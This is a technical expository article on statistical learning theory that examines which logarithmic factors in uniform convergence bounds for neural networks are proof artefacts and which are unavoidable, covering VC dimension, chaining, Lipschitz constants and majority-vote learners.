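# Logarithmic factors in uniform convergence bounds for neural networks: parameter count, depth and the Lipschitz constant

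## Uniform convergence and the logarithm in its bounds

In statistical learning theory, a uniform convergence bound guarantees that, for every function in a collection, the error rate on a training sample lies within a stated distance of the error rate on new data. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the modern form of the theory around 1970, and it is still the textbook account of why a rule fitted to a finite sample should work outside it. For deep neural networks, the stated distance is usually the square root of a fraction, with the number of adjustable weights times a logarithm in the numerator and the number of training examples in the denominator. The quantity inside the logarithm varies from paper to paper and may be the number of weights, the number of examples, the largest allowed weight, or a constant for how sharply the output reacts to a change in the weights. The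 logarithm is sometimes left over from a crude proof, but sometimes no proof could remove it because the distance between the two error rates includes it in the worst case.

### Training error, true error and the gap between them

Suppose we want to label photographs as cats or dogs, and we draw a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled photographs independently from a source $D$. The training error $\mathrm{err}_S(h)$ of a function $h$ from photographs to labels is the fraction of $S$ that $h$ mislabels. The true error $\mathrm{err}_D(h)$ is the probability that $h$ mislabels a new photograph from $D$. The generalisation gap is the absolute difference $|\mathrm{err}_D(h)-\mathrm{err}_S(h)|$.

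If someone writes $h$ down before seeing any data, the gap is a matter of coin flips. Each photograph is an independent trial that $h$ fails with probability $\mathrm{err}_D(h)$, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of such trials strays from its mean:

$$P\big(|\mathrm{err}_D(h)-\mathrm{err}_S(h)|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 10,000 photographs the gap is below 1.7 percentage points with probability 99%.

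A learning algorithm chooses $h$ after seeing the sample, which violates the condition that $h$ be fixed first. For example, a lookup table that stores the training labels and outputs "cat" for everything else has zero training error, but its true error is about one half if half of all new photographs show dogs. Hoeffding's inequality would apply to this table if we had chosen it before drawing the sample, but we built it from the sample's labels. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), identifies this dependence between the learned function and the sample as the flaw in the naive argument.

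Uniform convergence repairs this by brute force. Fix a hypothesis class $\mathcal H$, the set of functions the learner may choose from, and ask that the largest gap in the class,

$$\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}|\mathrm{err}_D(h)-\mathrm{err}_S(h)|,$$

be small. Then it does not matter how the learner chose. There is a second benefit, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove in two lines: if every gap is at most $\varepsilon/2$, the function with the lowest training error has a true error within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class.

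Practitioners mostly measure error on a held-out test set rather than rely on these bounds. Hardt and Recht (2021) remark in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that a test set would hardly be needed if theory already supplied a usable guarantee. The bounds are interesting more for how they relate the size of a function class to a weaker guarantee.

### What a finite class costs

When $\mathcal H$ is finite the price is easy to compute. Call a function bad if its gap exceeds $\varepsilon$. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that any one function is bad to $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The union bound, which is the observation that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities, then gives

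$$P(\text{some } h\in\mathcal H \text{ is bad})\le 2|\mathcal H|\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Set the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the class has a gap of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal H|+\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound depends on the logarithm of the class's size (logarithms are natural throughout unless a base appears) because the failure probability of a single function falls exponentially in $n$. Doubling the class therefore requires $\log 2/(2\varepsilon^2)$ extra examples, or about 3,500 at $\varepsilon=0.01$, however large the class already is. With 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, going from one function to a million raises the bound on the gap from 1.6 to 3.1 percentage points.

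The union bound is loose when functions are similar. If two classifiers disagree on only one photograph in a billion, a sample that gives a misleading estimate of one's error nearly always does the same for the other, but the union bound counts the probability of such samples twice. Much of the later theory consists of ways to avoid this double counting.

### A running example

The simplest kind of neural network computes in $L$ layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds an offset to every entry, and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The width $m$ is the number of units in a layer, $d$ is the dimension of the input, $p$ is the total number of weights and offsets, and $B$ is the largest absolute value any of them may have.

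For example, a network with $L=24$ and $m=1{,}024$ has 24 square matrices of side 1,024, which hold $p\approx 25$ million weights in total. This is a small network by the standards of 2026, but with $n=1{,}000{,}000$ training examples it has about 25 weights per example. It is therefore overparameterised, meaning that it has more parameters than examples.

A real-valued weight can take infinitely many values, so the finite-class bound does not apply directly. But a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so it can represent only finitely many networks. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the use of this fact the discretisation trick. With 64-bit weights there are at most $2^{64p}$ different networks, and the logarithm of this number is $64\,p\log 2$. In the running example the logarithm is 1.1 billion and the bound on the gap is 23.6. A gap between two error rates cannot exceed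 1, so the bound is uninformative. With one bit per weight it would still be about 3.

The 64 in that count is $\log_2$ of the number of values a weight can take, and it depends on the machine, which is odd for a law of learning. The measures for infinite classes address how finely we need to distinguish the weights.

### Measuring infinite classes

**Covering numbers.** The covering number $N(\varepsilon)$ of a class is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class lies within distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them. Its logarithm is the metric entropy. For example, $\lceil 1/(2\varepsilon)\rceil$ constant functions cover all constants between 0 and 1. With $p$ independent coordinates, this number is raised to the power $p$, so the entropy becomes $p\log\lceil 1/(2\varepsilon)\rceil$. The familiar product of a parameter count and a logarithm therefore arises even without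 a neural network.

**VC dimension.** A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points 0 or 1, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension $V$ (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Threshold rules on a line, which assign 1 to numbers below a threshold $a$ and 0 to the rest, have $V=1$ because they can give a single point either label but cannot label the smaller of two points 0 and the larger 1.

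The discretisation trick greatly overcounts capacity in this example. A 64-bit machine can store up to $2^{64}$ thresholds, so the finite-class bound counts 64 bits, although the VC dimension is 1. Counting parameters can also underestimate capacity. The class of rules $x\mapsto\lceil\tfrac12\sin(\theta x)\rceil$ has a single parameter $\theta$ but infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough oscillation can match any labelling of suitably chosen points. Since $p$ alone does not determine capacity, the useful quantity is capacity per parameter, where capacity is measured by $V$, the metric entropy or the number of stored bits.

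**Rademacher complexity.** Attach a random sign $\sigma_i=\pm1$ to each of the $n$ sample points, find the function in the class that correlates best with the signs, and average the result:

$$R=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\Big].$$

The Rademacher complexity $R$ is 0 for a class with one function and 1 for a class of $\pm1$-valued functions that shatters the sample. In expectation, the largest amount by which a function's true error exceeds its training error is at most twice the expected Rademacher complexity of the class of losses. A finite class of $N$ functions with values $\pm1$ has $R\le\sqrt{2\log N/n}$, which contains the same $\log N$ as the union bound.

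### The rate for a VC class

For classification the VC dimension settles the matter up to constants. By what Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, the number of examples needed to bring every gap below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, whatever the source of the data, lies between two constant multiples of

$$\frac{V+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

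Solving for $\varepsilon$ at a fixed confidence gives a worst-case uniform gap of order $\sqrt{V/n}$. Neither the upper nor the lower bound multiplies $V$ by a logarithm of $n$. So if $V$ itself contains a logarithm, as it does for several kinds of network, the rate contains it too.

Many texts nonetheless include a logarithm next to $V$. The short proof of the upper bound counts labellings. A class of dimension $V$ can label $n$ points in at most $(en/V)^V$ ways when $n>V+1$, and a union bound over these labellings gives a gap of order $\sqrt{V\log(en/V)/n}$. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove this looser version. The sharper one comes from chaining, which applies the union bound at many resolutions instead of one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) also states the theorem with the extra $\log(n/V)$.

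The sharper theorem does not necessarily give a smaller bound. *Bounding the expectation of the supremum of an empirical process* (2014) gives two bounds for the same class, in which $\sigma$ caps how much the functions fluctuate. Divided by $n$ to match the gap, the first has leading term $2\sqrt2\,\sigma\sqrt{V\log n/n}$, and the second is $72\,\sigma\sqrt{V\log(4e^2/\sigma)/n}$, which has no $\log n$ when $\sigma$ stays fixed. Because its constant is larger, the second becomes the smaller one, for $\sigma$ up to 1, only when $\log n$ passes roughly 2,200. At a million examples $\log n$ is 13.8. Removing a logarithm of the sample size improves how the bound scales, but the constants may matter more at any sample size anyone will ever collect.

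### Four logarithms that look alike

Papers write "up to logarithmic factors" as if the factors were interchangeable. They come from different places and differ greatly in size. A formula by Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, pulls them apart. For ReLU networks with depth at most $L$, width at most $m$, weights of size at most $B\ge1$ and inputs in the unit cube, the metric entropy at resolution $\varepsilon$ is at most a constant times

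$$m^2L\,\big[\,L\log(m+1)+L\log B+\log(1/\varepsilon)\,\big].$$

When width and depth are both at least 60, the same expression with a smaller constant is also a lower bound. The threshold of 60 was chosen to make the proof convenient, but the lower bound as stated does not cover the running example, which has 24 layers. The factor $m^2L$ is essentially $p$. The bracket contains one logarithm each for width, weight size and resolution, and depth multiplies the first two but not the third.

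| Inside the logarithm | Where it comes from | Size in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size $n$, or resolution $1/\varepsilon$ | Counting labellings of $n$ points, or laying a grid of spacing tied to $\varepsilon$ | 13.8 for $n$; 4.6 for $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
| Parameter count $p$, or width $m$ | Each unit adds up $m$ terms, so many small weight errors accumulate | 17.0 for $p$; 6.9 for $m$, or 166 over 24 layers |
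| Weight size $B$ | The grid has to span $[-B,B]$, and every layer can stretch its input in proportion to $B$ | 0 at $B=1$; 2.3 at $B=10$, or 55 over 24 layers |
| Lipschitz constant $J$ | Translating a tolerance in the output into a tolerance in the weights | At most 170 at $B=1$ |

The entries get merged because proofs often turn one logarithm into another. Stopping at resolution $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt n$ turns $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ into $\tfrac12\log n$. When a proof bounds a VC dimension by counting labellings, the largest $n$ for which the class still shatters a set of $n$ points is not much larger than $p$, so $\log n$ becomes $\log p$. And $\log p$ is about $2\log m+\log L$, so for networks of moderate depth the logarithm of the parameter count is little more than twice the logarithm of the width.

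The last row is the easiest to misread, because a logarithmic dependence on the constant $J$ can hide a factor of the depth $L$. Here $J$ is the most the network's output can change per unit change of its weights. If weights within $\varepsilon/J$ of each other always give outputs within $\varepsilon$, then a grid on the cube $[-B,B]^p$ yields a cover of the networks, with entropy at most $p\log\lceil BJ/\varepsilon\rceil$. Ou and Bölcskei measure a change of weights by its largest entry and bound $J$ by $L(m+1)^LB^{L-1}$. This bound is exponential in $L$, so its logarithm grows roughly linearly with $L$. In the running example with $B=1$, the bound on $J$ is about $10^{73}$.

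### Three Lipschitz constants

A function is Lipschitz with constant $K$ if its output never changes by more than $K$ times the change in its argument. This literature uses Lipschitz constants with respect to three different arguments, and authors tend to use the same letter for all three constants.

$J$ describes how the output responds to changes in the weights, while $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ describes how it responds to changes in the input, such as a slight change to the photograph, with the network held fixed. For $f(x)=wx$ with inputs up to 1 and weights up to 100, the output changes by at most 1 per unit of weight and by up to 100 per unit of input. $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ depends only on the function, while $J$ also depends on how the weights describe it. For example, multiplying the weights and offsets of one ReLU layer by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the function and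 its $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ unchanged, but changes the output's sensitivity to the individual weights.

The third constant, $\rho$, is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, the penalty assigned to a prediction. It limits how fast the loss can change with the network's output. Where $\rho$ appears in a bound depends on the method of proof. By the contraction lemma, composing a class with a $\rho$-Lipschitz loss multiplies its Rademacher complexity by at most $\rho$, so $\rho$ multiplies the complexity term in the bound. A covering argument instead covers the outputs at resolution $\varepsilon/\rho$, which puts $\rho$ inside the logarithm. The plain error count jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no finite $\rho$. This is one reason classification needs the VC dimension or a smoother substitute loss.

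For an example of how these run together, take a bound that Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, reproduce from earlier work. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a bounded, full-dimensional set of weights, it limits the gap, once $n$ is large enough, to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p\log(nK^2)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the weights, in effect $\rho J$. Sample size and sensitivity share one logarithm. With $\rho=1$ and the bound on $J$ from the running example, that logarithm is about 353, of which the sample size contributes 14.

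### Artefact or real

A logarithm in an upper bound is an artefact if someone can prove an upper bound on the same quantity, for the same class, without it. It is real if someone can prove a lower bound that contains it. Until someone proves one of these, the question is open. Even if every known proof produces a logarithm, that is weak evidence that it is real, because many of the proofs share their main steps.

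The $\log(n/V)$ beside a VC dimension is an artefact in this sense. A much larger logarithmic factor in regression, the prediction of a numerical value, was also an artefact. Ou and Bölcskei removed a factor of $\log^6 n$ from the best known rate at which deep networks can estimate a Lipschitz function. At a million examples, $\log^6 n$ is about seven million, or seven times the sample size.

*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with $p$ parameters and $L$ layers lies between $c\,pL\log(p/L)$ and $C\,pL\log p$ for constants $c$ and $C$. Unless the depth is nearly as large as the parameter count, both bounds are of order $pL\log p$. This logarithm is part of the VC dimension $V$, and the rate $\sqrt{V/n}$ has a matching lower bound, so no proof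 can remove the logarithm for the class as a whole. The lower bound on the VC dimension comes from a network built for the purpose, with most of its parameters near the input, and other architectures of the same size may have a smaller VC dimension.

The words "the same quantity" in the test matter because a lower bound on $V$ carries over to the uniform gap, but a lower bound on the metric entropy at one resolution does not carry over so directly. The entropy of a $p$-dimensional family can grow like $p\log(1/\varepsilon)$ while the gap is only of order $\sqrt{p/n}$, with no logarithm of $n$, so a logarithm that is real in the covering number can still be an artefact in the rate.

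Even a genuine logarithm in the worst-case bound need not show up in any trained network. The lower bound behind $\sqrt{V/n}$ chooses the data to suit the class. It spreads the examples evenly over $V$ points that the class shatters and gives each point a random label with a small bias towards one value, proportional to $\varepsilon$. With fewer than $V/(512\,\varepsilon^2)$ examples, there are too few labels per point to detect the bias reliably, and for every learning method there is some pattern of biases for which, with probability at least 1/8, its true error is at least $\varepsilon$ above the best in the class. Natural data, such as photographs of cats and dogs, are not arranged this way. The supremum also runs over every setting of the weights, including settings that gradient descent would never reach from an ordinary starting point, and Leroux and colleagues regard bounds over the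 whole parameter space as vacuous for deep networks. Zhao makes a similar point about counting labellings, since the count includes every pattern the architecture could produce, however unlikely that pattern is on natural data.

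## Classes whose parameters enter smoothly

A uniform convergence bound holds for any class of functions, neural networks or not, in which a small change in the parameters always produces a small change in the output. The usual proof gives a bound with the sample size $n$ and the Lipschitz constant $J$ inside the same logarithm. A more careful proof removes $n$ from the logarithm, but no proof can remove $J$ for every such class, because there is a one-parameter family whose capacity grows with $\log J$.

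### One grid and a union bound

Let the parameter vector $\theta$ range over a set $\Theta$ in $p$ dimensions, and let $D$ be its diameter, the largest distance between two of its points. Write $f_\theta(z)$ for the loss on example $z$, assume that it lies between 0 and 1, and assume that

$$|f_\theta(z)-f_{\theta'}(z)|\le J\,\|\theta-\theta'\|\quad\text{for every } z.$$

Here $J$ absorbs the Lipschitz constant $\rho$ of the loss.

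We first replace $\Theta$ by a finite grid. We choose points of $\Theta$ that are more than $r$ apart until no more can be added. Every point of $\Theta$ then lies within $r$ of a chosen one, since otherwise we could have added it. The balls of radius $r/2$ around the chosen points do not overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius $D+r/2$. Comparing volumes shows that there are at most $(1+2D/r)^p$ chosen points.

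Now set $r=\alpha/J$. Moving from any $\theta$ to its nearest grid point changes the loss on every example by at most $\alpha$. The training error and the true error therefore each change by at most $\alpha$, and the gap between them by at most $2\alpha$. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound control the gap on the grid, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every function in the class has a gap of at most

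$$2\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{p\log(1+2DJ/\alpha)+\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

We are free to choose $\alpha$, and taking $\alpha=1/\sqrt n$ gives a gap of order $\sqrt{p\log(DJn)/n}$. Kakade, in *Uniform and Empirical Covering Numbers*, states the same trade-off for any class with finite covers and chooses the best $\alpha$ at the end.

The choice of $\alpha$ hardly matters as long as it is small. With $p=100$, $n=1{,}000{,}000$, $DJ=10$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is 0.040 at $\alpha=0.01$, 0.024 at $\alpha=0.001$ and 0.025 at $\alpha=0.0001$. Reducing $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.0001 may multiply the number of grid points by $10^{100}$, but this only raises the numerator under the root from about 996 to 1,226.

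The argument also works when $\Theta$ is a lower-dimensional subset of the parameter space. In the version that Leroux and colleagues reproduce, the factor in front of the logarithm is the Minkowski dimension of $\Theta$, which measures how fast the number of grid points needed to cover $\Theta$ grows as the grid gets finer. For a curve, this dimension can be 1 even if the parameter space has a million dimensions.

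### Chaining removes the sample size

The union bound treats the gaps at two neighbouring grid points as if they were unrelated, although they are nearly equal. Chaining instead bounds the small difference between the gaps.

Sarkar's *Uniform Law of Large Numbers* bounds the Rademacher complexity $R$ using grids of functions at resolutions $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac14$ and so on. The grid at resolution $2^{-k}$ contains $N_k$ functions. At resolution 1 a single function is enough, since all losses lie between 0 and 1. The construction links each function in grid $k$ to the nearest function in grid $k-1$. Any function in the class is then the starting function plus a sum of successively shorter links.

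The starting function contributes nothing to $R$, because a fixed function has zero average correlation with random signs. At level $k$ there are at most $N_k$ links, and each has size at most $2\cdot2^{-k}$. The bound $\sqrt{2\log N/n}$ for a finite class scales with the size of its functions, so level $k$ contributes at most

$$2\cdot 2^{-k}\sqrt{\frac{2\log N_k}{n}},\qquad \log N_k\le p\log(1+2DJ\,2^k)\le p\,\big[\log(1+2DJ)+k\log2\big].$$

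The square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, so adding up the levels gives

$$R\le2\sqrt{\frac{2p}{n}}\;\sum_{k\ge1}2^{-k}\Big(\sqrt{\log(1+2DJ)}+\sqrt{k\log2}\Big)\le2\sqrt{\frac{2p}{n}}\,\Big(\sqrt{\log(1+2DJ)}+1.13\Big).$$

The table lists both terms for $DJ=10$. Level 10 has resolution $1/1{,}024$, which is about $1/\sqrt n$ for a million examples.

| Level $k$ | $2^{-k}\sqrt{\log(1+2DJ)}$ | $2^{-k}\sqrt{k\log 2}$ |
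|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.872 | 0.416 |
| 2 | 0.436 | 0.294 |
| 3 | 0.218 | 0.180 |
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Sum over all levels | 1.745 | 1.122 |

In the single-grid proof, the logarithm of $n$ came from the term $k\log2$ at the finest level, where $k$ is about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$. Chaining still includes that term, but multiplies it by $2^{-k}$, which is about $1/\sqrt n$. With these weights, the second column adds up to a constant however many levels we include. The term $\log(1+2DJ)$ is the same at every level, including the coarse levels, which have the largest weights. Since the weights $2^{-k}$ add up to 1, the weighted sum of this term is still $\log(1+2DJ)$.

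Dudley's entropy integral is the continuous form of this sum, and it bounds $R$ by a constant times $n^{-1/2}\int_0^1\sqrt{\log N(\varepsilon)}\,d\varepsilon$. The integral converges here because the metric entropy grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For classes whose entropy grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$ or faster, the integral is infinite and the chain has to stop at a finite resolution.

As with VC classes, the better rate comes with larger constants. In the example with 100 parameters, chaining bounds the expected gap by $2R\le0.16$, while the single grid gave 0.024.

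For parameters in a unit ball, Sarkar's bound for this kind of class is $J\sqrt{p/n}$, with no logarithm, whereas a single grid gives $J\sqrt{p\log(nJ)/n}$. This is consistent with the calculation above because Sarkar does not cap the range of the functions, so the chain starts at a resolution of about $DJ$ instead of 1. At that resolution the logarithm is a constant, but the links are $DJ$ times longer, so $J$ becomes a factor in front of the root. The bound without the logarithm is better when $DJ$ is below 1. For deep networks, where the known bounds on $J$ grow exponentially with depth, only the bound with the logarithm is useful.

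### Haussler's packing bound

The plain error count has no finite $J$, but chaining does not use the parameters directly. It requires only covers whose size at a given resolution does not depend on $n$, and David Haussler proved in 1995 that every VC class has such covers.

As *On weak ε-nets and the Radon number* (2017) states the theorem, for a class of VC dimension $V$, any distribution over the inputs and any $\eta>0$, there are at most $(4e^2/\eta)^V$ functions in the class such that every other function disagrees with one of them on a set of probability below $\eta$. For functions with values 0 and 1, the root-mean-square distance is the square root of the probability of disagreement. Setting $\eta=\varepsilon^2$ therefore gives a cover at resolution $\varepsilon$ with

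$$\log N(\varepsilon)\le V\log(4e^2/\varepsilon^2).$$

We can take the distribution to be the sample itself, with weight $1/n$ on each point. Level $k$ of the chain then has $\log N_k\le V(3.39+1.39\,k)$, and the same sum as before gives $R\le7\sqrt{V/n}$, without the extra $\log(n/V)$.

Haussler's proof is hard, although *A Note on the Size-Sensitive Packing Lemma* (2015) reports that Bernard Chazelle simplified it. A weaker bound is easy to prove. Suppose $M$ functions in the class pairwise disagree with probability more than $\eta$, and draw $s=2\log M/\eta$ random points, rounded up. Any two of the functions agree on all of these points with probability at most $e^{-\eta s}\le M^{-2}$. There are fewer than $M^2/2$ pairs, so some draw separates every pair. The $M$ functions then give $M$ different labellings of $s$ points, and a class of dimension $V$ gives at most $(es/V)^V$ labellings.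 Solving for $M$ gives about $(\tfrac{C}{\eta}\log\tfrac1\eta)^V$ for a constant $C$, which is Haussler's bound with an extra logarithm inside the brackets.

This weaker version would give the same rate. The extra factor adds only $V\log\log(1/\eta)$ to the entropy, and chaining sums that term to a constant too. The $\log n$ disappears because neither cover depends on the sample size.

Threshold rules on a line, with $V=1$, are the classical case. The largest gap in this class is the largest distance between the fraction of sample values below a point and the true probability of falling below it. Sarkar shows that counting labellings gives a bound of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ on this distance, while chaining gives a bound of order $1/\sqrt n$, the best possible rate.

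### One sine wave that needs the logarithm

For some classes, a better argument could remove $\log(DJ)$ as well. One example is $f_\theta(x)=\min(\theta x,1)$ with $x$ between 0 and 1 and $\theta$ between 0 and $B$. It has $J=1$ and $D=B$, so the bound grows with $\log B$. But increasing $\theta$ never lowers an output, so for any cut-off between the labels, each point's label changes at most once as $\theta$ goes from 0 to $B$. The class therefore cannot shatter two points, however large $B$ is.

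The sine function behaves differently. Let $f_\theta(x)=\sin(\theta x)$, again with $J=1$, $D=B$ and one parameter, and label $x$ by the sign of the output. Take the points $x_i=8^{-i}$ for $i=1,\dots,k$, and suppose someone hands us an arbitrary list of $k$ labels. We write $\theta$ in base 8, with one digit per label:

$$\theta=2\pi\,\big(a_1+8a_2+\dots+8^{k-1}a_k\big),\qquad a_i=2\ \text{for a plus},\quad a_i=6\ \text{for a minus}.$$

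Multiplying by $x_i$ shifts the digits $i$ places to the right. The digits still in front of the point add whole turns of the circle, which don't change the sine. The first digit after the point is $a_i$. A digit of 2 gives two eighths of a turn, where the sine is 1, and a digit of 6 gives six eighths, where it is $-1$. The later digits add at most $6/56$ of a turn, so the output still has the right sign and an absolute value of at least $\cos(2\pi\cdot6/56)\approx0.78$.

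For the labels plus, minus, plus, the digits are 2, 6 and 2, so $\theta=2\pi(2+48+128)=2\pi\cdot178\approx1{,}118$. The outputs at $1/8$, $1/64$ and $1/512$ are 1.00, $-0.98$ and 0.82.

The largest $\theta$ this construction needs is below $5.4\cdot8^k$, so with $\theta\le B$ we can realise every labelling of $k=\lfloor\log_8(B/5.4)\rfloor$ points with a margin of 0.78. The upper limit on $k$ also follows from $J$. Two parameters that give different labellings with this margin produce outputs at least 1.56 apart at some point, so the parameters also differ by at least 1.56. At most $1+B/1.56$ such parameters fit between 0 and $B$, so $k\le\log_2(1+B/1.56)$. At $B=10^6$, the class can label at most between 5 and 19 points in every way with this margin. Both limits grow like $\log B$, and they differ by a factor of about three for large $B$.

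This carries over to the rate. Build a sample with $n/k$ copies of each point and attach random signs. At each point the signs add up to at least $\sqrt{n/(2k)}$ in absolute value on average, and some $\theta$ matches the direction of all $k$ sums with outputs of at least 0.78. So

$$R\ge0.55\sqrt{k/n},$$

which is of order $\sqrt{\log B/n}$, the same order as the chaining bound. By the test for artefacts, then, $\log(DJ)$ is real for this family. For $p$ parameters, let each input carry an index $j$ along with the number $x$, and let the output be $\sin(\theta_jx)$. This class can label $pk$ points in every way, so its capacity is of order $p\log B$.

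Every output is at least 0.78 away from zero, and moving $\theta$ by 0.1 in either direction changes no label, so the single parameter does not rely on tiny differences in the output. The leading digits of $\theta$ encode the labels, using about three bits per label. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke use a one-parameter family for a related purpose in their work on fitting noisy labels.

Without a limit on $\theta$, the construction works for every $k$ and the capacity is infinite. Limiting $\theta$ alone does not always help, because only the product $DJ$ matters. If we multiply the inputs by $8^k$ and divide $\theta$ by the same number, all outputs stay the same, but now $\theta$ is below 5.4 and $J$ is $8^{k-1}$.

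This is also why whole-number inputs behave as they do in Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*. The signs of $\sin(ax)$ on the natural numbers form a class of infinite VC dimension, even though all values of $a$ beyond $2\pi$ are redundant there. When the inputs are whole numbers of limited size, Huang and Li prove that the capacity of two-layer sine networks is at most proportional to the number of parameters, up to logarithms, and one of these logarithms contains the largest input. (Their networks choose among several labels, so they measure capacity by the Natarajan dimension, which extends the VC dimension to that case.)

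Their task shows that oscillation can also be useful. The network has to add $m$ whole numbers and give the remainder after division by $q$. For any fixed $m$, a sine network with two hidden units can do this exactly, while a ReLU network of the same form needs at least $(m-q)/(q+2)$ hidden units.

### Activations that cannot oscillate for ever

The sine wave and the clipped line differ in how often a label can change as $\theta$ increases. Suppose each input's label changes at most $M$ times. Then the labels of $k$ inputs change at most $Mk$ times in total, and these changes cut the range of $\theta$ into at most $Mk+1$ intervals. The labelling is constant inside each interval but may differ at the cut points. Ignoring the cut points, shattering the $k$ inputs requires $2^k\le Mk+1$. For the clipped line $M=1$, so $k\le1$. For the sine $M$ is about $B/\pi$, so $k$ is at most roughly $\log_2B$.

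If $M$ stays finite when the parameter is unlimited, so does the capacity. A general condition from mathematical logic, definability in an o-minimal structure, guarantees this. An o-minimal structure is a collection of sets in spaces of every dimension. It contains all sets described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, and it is closed under unions, intersections, complements, products and projections. Every set of real numbers in the collection must be a finite union of points and intervals. A function is definable in the structure if its graph belongs to the collection. The sine on the whole line is not definable in any o-minimal structure, because it is zero at infinitely many separate points. The exponential function is definable in one, and so are the common activations built from it, such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent.

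Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample Complexity*, prove that if every operation in a fixed network is definable, jointly in its inputs and its parameters, then every gap is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ once

$$n\ge C\,\frac{K+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The constant $C$ is universal, and $K$ depends on the architecture but not on the size of the weights. The result covers transformers with a fixed sequence length, convolutional networks and most other standard designs. A grid on the parameter set could not have given this result, because the diameter $D$ is infinite when the weights are unlimited. The theorem still allows sine waves if they can oscillate only a limited number of times. For example, many transformers mark the position of a word with sine waves of fixed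 frequency, which are definable because the positions are limited. If training adjusts the frequencies, the theorem requires a limit on them.

So the bound need not contain $\log B$, even when the weights are large. But the theorem gives no formula for $K$, which may be much larger than $p$. For ReLU networks of depth $L$, the VC dimension can be as large as order $pL\log p$, which depends on the depth but not on the size of the weights. For regression with a bounded loss, Kratsios and colleagues have $K\log^2(K/\varepsilon)$ in place of $K$, so the upper bound again contains a logarithm of the resolution.

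### When the labels contain no noise

Suppose some function in the class labels every example correctly. An empirical risk minimiser then returns any function that fits the whole sample. In this noiseless case the error falls like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, because a function with true error $\varepsilon$ labels all $n$ examples correctly with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-\varepsilon n}$, and the exponent contains $\varepsilon$ where Hoeffding's inequality has $\varepsilon^2$.

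The logarithm of the sample size comes back at this faster rate. In the classical bound that Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, takes as the starting point, every function that fits the sample has, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a true error of at most

$$\frac2n\Big(V\log_2\frac{2en}{V}+\log_2\frac2\delta\Big).$$

Put as a number of examples, this is of order $(V\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$. The best lower bound that applies to every learner is of order $(V+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$.

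Chaining cannot close this gap, because the logarithm is unavoidable for some empirical risk minimisers. Consider 10,000 equally likely inputs and the class of functions that label at most 10 of them 1 and the rest 0, so that $V=10$. Suppose the correct function is 0 everywhere, and the learner assigns a 1 to up to ten inputs that are missing from the sample. After 69,000 random examples, about ten inputs are still missing, and the learner mislabels nearly all of them. Its error is close to 0.1%, which is about seven times $V/n$, in line with $\log(10{,}000/10)\approx 6.9$. In general, the learner's error is about $\tfrac Vn\log\tfrac nV$ when the number of inputs is chosen to suit $n$.

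The logarithm here comes from the learner, because the function that is 0 everywhere is also in the class, fits the same sample and makes no errors. For some classes, though, every learner that returns a function from the class misses the optimal rate, as shown by lower bounds cited in *Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024).

Taking a majority vote over several functions removes the logarithm of $n$. Hanneke trains an empirical risk minimiser on many overlapping parts of the sample and takes the majority vote, which can be a function outside the class and has error at most $\tfrac{1800}{n+1}(V+\log\tfrac{18}\delta)$. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proves the same rate for bagging, a standard method from the 1990s that trains on random resamples of the data. The simplest scheme splits the sample into three equal blocks, trains on each and takes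 the majority vote. Aden-Ali and colleagues proved that its expected error is of order $V/n$, and Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, completed the high-probability version, with a constant of $10^7$.

Voting works because the majority is wrong on an input only if at least two of the three functions are wrong there. In the example with 10,000 inputs, each block of 23,000 examples misses about 1,000 inputs. If the learner always puts 1s on the first ten missing inputs in some fixed order, each function has ten mistakes, but any two functions share only about one. The majority is therefore wrong on two or three inputs, compared with about nine for a single function trained on the full sample.

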